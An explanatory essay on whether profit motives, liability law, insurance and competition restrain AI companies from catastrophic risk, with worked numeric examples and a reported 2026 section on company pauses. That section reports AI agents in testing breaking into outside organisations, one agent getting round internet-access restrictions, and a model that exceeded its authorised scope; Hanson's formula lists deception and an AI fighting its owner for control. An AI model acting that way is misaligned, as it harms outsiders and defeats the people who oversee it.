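A few owners could also lose control later, because each would have a reason to let machines make more of the decisions as long as they competed with one another. An owner with no rivals would not face that pressure, just as the monopolist in the Layoff Trap model automates no more than is good for its profits. But ending competition this way would protect one person's control while everyone else lost out. An agreement among many firms and states could ease the pressure without putting one owner in charge, but each would have to trust the others to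 keep to it.

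## Why the pursuit of profit might prevent catastrophe, and where that fails

Some economists and investors expect the pursuit of profit to restrain firms long before competition takes control away from people. Firms need customers, as the first section noted, and their owners also want to stay alive and avoid legal action.

### How profit restrains a firm

The economist Robin Hanson argues in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that the pursuit of profit might prevent catastrophe. He expects AI to develop under ordinary "lawful capitalism", with many competing suppliers and mostly gradual change. Suppliers test their systems closely because testing is cheap and failures bring lawsuits and embarrassment. When a system misbehaves, the harm falls mostly on its maker and its customers, so both have reason to look for faults early. Hanson compares the worst failures to military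 coups, or to managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad but rarely threaten the rest of the world.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, sets out the same incentives in more detail. Buyers who know that a product is unsafe pay less for it or go elsewhere. A firm with a record of accidents loses its reputation, courts make it compensate victims, and regulators can fine it or restrict what it sells. Askell and her colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they mostly assume it for the sake of argument. Employees who care about other people would usually push a company further towards caution.

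Lawsuits can protect people harmed by AI systems they didn't buy. A customer harmed by a system can switch to another supplier, but a stranger whose identity the system steals can't put that pressure on the company. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that courts can act even if experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, because damages depend on the harm that actually happens. A regulator who has to approve a product in advance can't avoid that disagreement.

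Some investors think companies can make money by selling safety. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston points out that billions of people board aircraft each year because decades of work have made flying safe, and that cybersecurity is now a $300 billion industry. His investment fund owns stakes in the AI safety companies he praises, so he gains if readers agree with him. But he concedes that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from AI systems with the wrong aims. That concession deserves more weight than his examples because it goes against his commercial interest.

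### Harm that never reaches the firm

All these incentives work only if the harm a firm causes also hurts the firm. Buyers can reject only faults they can see, and a court can hold a firm liable only if someone can trace the harm to it. The harm also has to come soon enough to influence the managers who make the decision, and the firm has to be able to pay for the harm.

| Harm | Visible? | Traceable to one firm? | Soon enough? | Payable? |
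|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives customers wrong answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent breaks into another company | Usually, after a delay | Often | Yes | Usually |
| Many firms' systems gradually take decisions away from people | Barely | No | No | Unclear |
| A catastrophe costs $100 trillion | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps not | No |

Askell and colleagues give several reasons why AI often fails to meet these conditions. Buyers of AI are largely unable to inspect it, just as passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software. The developers may not know how risky a system is either, because they cannot fully explain its decisions. Some harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, is too diffuse to pin on anyone. If a single new system were far ahead of everything before it, it could also do irreversible harm before buyers or courts had time to react.

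Different expectations about how suddenly AI will improve explain much of the disagreement with Hanson. If AI improves gradually, small failures should come first and make firms more careful. If it improves in sudden leaps, the first serious failure could be catastrophic, leaving firms no chance to learn from it.

### A risk that pays for the firm but not for society

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion could earn an expected $50 billion by releasing a powerful model early. The release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. The firm can lose no more than it is worth.

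| | The firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected result | +$49 billion | −$50 billion |
| Highest risk at which the release pays | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |

The firm goes ahead, even if its managers know the odds exactly. It would also turn down a $10 billion precaution that halved the risk, because the precaution would save the firm only $0.5 billion in expected losses, although it would save society $50 billion. (The table counts the firm's profit as society's only gain. If customers gained another $60 billion, the release would be worth the risk for society too.)

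If the worst case were a smaller disaster costing $500 billion, the firm could pay for it in full, so its expected loss and society's would both be $0.5 billion. Liability can therefore work well for accidents whose damages a firm can afford to pay.

The shareholders' other investments also matter. Suppose they hold shares in every other large company, and that these companies would lose $40 trillion in the catastrophe. The shareholders' expected loss rises to $41 billion, still less than the $50 billion gain. If the other companies would lose $60 trillion, the shareholders would want the firm to stop. Pension funds and index funds own a little of almost everything, but they rarely decide when a company releases a product.

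A firm could also reach a large total risk through small steps. Fifty releases, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, carry a combined risk of almost 5 per cent. The firm would expect to profit from every one, yet it would only just break even on a single release with a 5 per cent risk. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, cited in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025), the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing an extinction-level event.

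### Damages that a firm cannot pay

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed how this weakens the threat of a lawsuit. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In the same way, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

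Whether liability leads a firm to take a precaution can depend on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose the firm in the example could halve the risk for $0.8 billion. Under strict liability it would not do so, because its expected damages would fall by only $0.5 billion. Under negligence, if a court would require the precaution, taking it would remove the firm's liability altogether. The firm would then pay for the precaution, because it would save $1 billion in expected damages.

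Shavell's result favours negligence for getting firms to take precautions, but it requires courts to know which precautions to demand. Weil doubts that they would ask the right questions about AI. He expects them to check whether an AI company followed standard safety practice, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Similarly, after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the journey was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He therefore prefers strict liability, which makes the company consider whether to build the system. His argument is convincing for harm the company can pay for, but when the risk is a catastrophe, neither rule would stop the firm in the example from going ahead.

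Insurance could in principle make a firm account for the losses that would fall on other people. A fair premium for covering the whole $100 trillion would be $100 billion, and a firm that had to pay it would cancel the release. But the firm would never buy such a policy voluntarily, since $99 billion of the premium would cover other people's losses. No insurer could pay out $100 trillion, either.

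Compulsory insurance for a smaller amount is more realistic. *Foom Liability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the most ambitious AI laboratories should have to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. If a firm takes one risk a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the fair premium is $100 million a year. That is 0.01% of the trillion-dollar firm's value, but the entire value of a start-up worth $100 million. The requirement would therefore do most to deter small firms from taking large risks.

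Insurers might also inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), Shavell finds that compulsory cover tends to make firms more careful only if insurers can observe how careful they are. Otherwise it can make firms less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. For this to work, AI companies would have to show insurers much more of their safety testing than they show the public.

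### Making firms pay for near misses

If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts could charge firms for the smaller accidents that might have become one. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one would cost the company no more. The article therefore recommends punitive damages, which exceed the harm to the victim. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American liability law, also recommends them for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure.

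This works only if near misses are common enough. Suppose that the release in the example also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident that reveals the danger. Punitive damages of $490 billion per accident would cancel the firm's expected profit of $49 billion, and the firm could just about pay them. If the chance were only 1 in 100, the damages would have to be $4.9 trillion, which the firm could not pay, and if there were no chance of a small accident, the threat of damages would not deter the firm at all.

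The court would also have to estimate how likely the accident was to become a catastrophe, which brings back the disagreement that Weil hopes lawsuits can avoid. Hanson's *Foom Liability* offers a mechanical rule instead. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself extremely fast.) The damages would be

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*,

where *H* is the harm to victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as deliberate deception, poor monitoring by the owner, or a system fighting its owner for control. If the harm is $5 million, *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3, a firm owes $6 million with no warning signs, $486 million with four and about $39 billion with all eight. Lawmakers would still have to guess the right value of *F*, but they could do so before an accident, when no particular company's survival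 depended on the answer.

Friedman would make AI companies pay for any catastrophic damage that a rival caused but could not cover, with riskier companies paying larger shares. Five companies worth $1 trillion each could pay at most $5 trillion, a twentieth of the loss in the example. The greater benefit might be that the companies would watch one another. Each rival with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would cost a company up to $1 billion in expected damages, so the company would have a financial reason to share safety research and object to a reckless release. American law firms already run joint insurance schemes, although they compete fiercely for clients.

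Critics argue that there is only weak evidence that lawsuits make companies more careful, even in ordinary cases. Lawsuits also take years, and there would be no courts to hear them after human extinction.

### Owners who would die too

Self-preservation can motivate restraint even without courts. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions an argument that countries have rarely used biological weapons, even though the treaty against them is weak, because the weapons might infect the user. An AI company's owners have a similar reason to hold back if they believe their product could kill everyone.

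They may still accept a small risk for a large reward. If the founder of the firm in the example owned a tenth of it, the release would earn her an expected $5 billion and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her. American loggers face about the same risk of a fatal accident each year for an ordinary wage. She might refuse because she also cares about her children or humanity, but then something other than profit is restraining her.

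Share prices are an even weaker restraint. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, Miller considers a listed firm whose AI becomes the central component of a vast new economy. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if the firm succeeds and nothing otherwise. A cautious plan has a 50 per cent chance of success and no risk of catastrophe, while a reckless plan has a 60 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. An investor who looks only at the payoff will pay $50 for a share under the cautious plan and $60 under the reckless one, because a share is worth nothing whether the firm goes bankrupt or everyone dies. Refusing to buy would not make the investor noticeably safer, since somebody else would buy the share.

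Miller is an economist who generally favours free markets, but he thinks competition could keep firms developing AI even if everyone involved would give up a lot of wealth for more safety. Employees are in the same position, because an engineer who resigns expects the company to replace her. In MIRI's interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, he accepts that his analysis of the firm becomes worthless if an extremely rapid leap in AI ability is unlikely enough. Hanson thinks such a leap is very unlikely, because each innovation normally adds only a little to what a firm can do.

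Even a government that counted everybody's interests might accept some risk. A 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, cited in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), analysed the trade-off between faster growth and existential risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that being alive at today's income is worth 100 units of well-being, and that AI would multiply everyone's income by eight. If each doubling of income adds 10 units, life with AI would be worth 130, and people should accept up to a 23 per cent chance of extinction (30/130). If no amount of money could add more than 5 units, they should accept less than 5 per cent. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much extra wealth benefits people who are already comfortable. It would also change if AI could cure diseases, because delaying AI would then mean more deaths.

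A firm's owners would receive far more of the gain than most people but face the same risk of death, so they can be expected to accept bigger gambles than the public would. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* also cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who show that society may do best to adopt a powerful technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and firms do not bear them all.

### More rivals, less caution

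Competition can lead firms to risk a disaster even if it would harm them as much as everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

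A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The paper calls *e* enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so that

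*s* = μ/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own AI. The table shows the risk when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | 90% |

How much enmity to assume depends on whose interests guide the decision. For a company that would go bankrupt if it lost the race, losing is about as bad as a disaster, so its enmity is close to 1. Its owners would still have their homes and families after a bankruptcy, so their enmity should be much lower. A manager who thinks only of the company may therefore take risks that its owners would reject for their own sake.

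More information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity (*e*) of 0.5, the risk rises from zero to about 42 per cent if both teams know each other's capability. The leader then sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, so it takes full precautions only when it is well ahead. Extra rivals can sometimes lower the risk. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 6) and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

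The model has a single finishing line and no customers, courts or regulators. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a race without an end, and that coming second can be an advantage because a follower learns from the leader's mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which profit greatly from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and buyers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. That supports Hanson's view that firms can compete safely, but only after governments have done much to make unsafe products expensive to sell.

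### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly when everyone can see how far ahead it is. Anthropic could change the pledge on its own because no law or contract with outsiders enforced it.

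In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed similar breaches later that month, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

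Hanson was right that companies test their systems intensively, but in these cases the testing itself harmed outsiders. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Hanson had allowed for harm to outsiders, and proposed extending liability and perhaps requiring insurance to deal with it.

Both companies then held back some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got round restrictions on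 its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause with no fixed end, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. This is the year's best evidence of restraint, because a company gave up a planned product on the basis of its own tests. But a profit-seeking firm should make the same decision, since few businesses would want an agent in their systems that might exceed its instructions. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous to the world but obedient to its customers.

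It is hard to separate profit from law, publicity and conscience as reasons for the pauses. Publicity probably affected the timing in August, because the attack on Hugging Face was already public. It explains less about the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI was under close scrutiny by then. Managers may also have been alarmed, and Askell and colleagues are right that companies consist of people who care about more than money. But managers who feared a lawsuit would have stopped too, so we cannot tell from the pauses which motive mattered more.

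The law seems to have worked mainly as a threat. The companies announced the pauses as their own decisions, but the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer regulator, was investigating AI companies. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In Europe, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty should cover cybersecurity breaches, because its purpose is to reduce companies' information advantage over governments. The need for this argument suggests that the duty was unclear when companies most needed to understand it.

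Investors do not appear to have punished OpenAI much for the breaches. In late September it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). The $1.4 trillion was only a target, and it might have been higher without the breaches. Still, a rise of that size makes it hard to believe that the threat of a lower valuation would keep a company careful.

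In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. One would expect this from a firm in a race that sincerely wanted to slow down, because it can accept inspection without its rivals but would lose ground if it slowed down without them. A leading company could also gain from an agreement that kept its rivals behind it, so those rivals had reason to examine the details.

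OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had delayed one of its own models, which supports his view that a company can restrain itself when it sees a problem. But delaying one product to fix it costs a company much less than agreeing to slow all of them.

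Chinese companies would also have to slow down for such an agreement to work fully. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues for slowing down after the break-ins, but acknowledges the objection that the danger might then come from Chinese models instead. A company can afford to stop for a few weeks to fix a fault that would also drive away customers. But if making the next generation of AI safe took years, a company that stopped alone could lose most of its business to rivals that had not solved the problem either.
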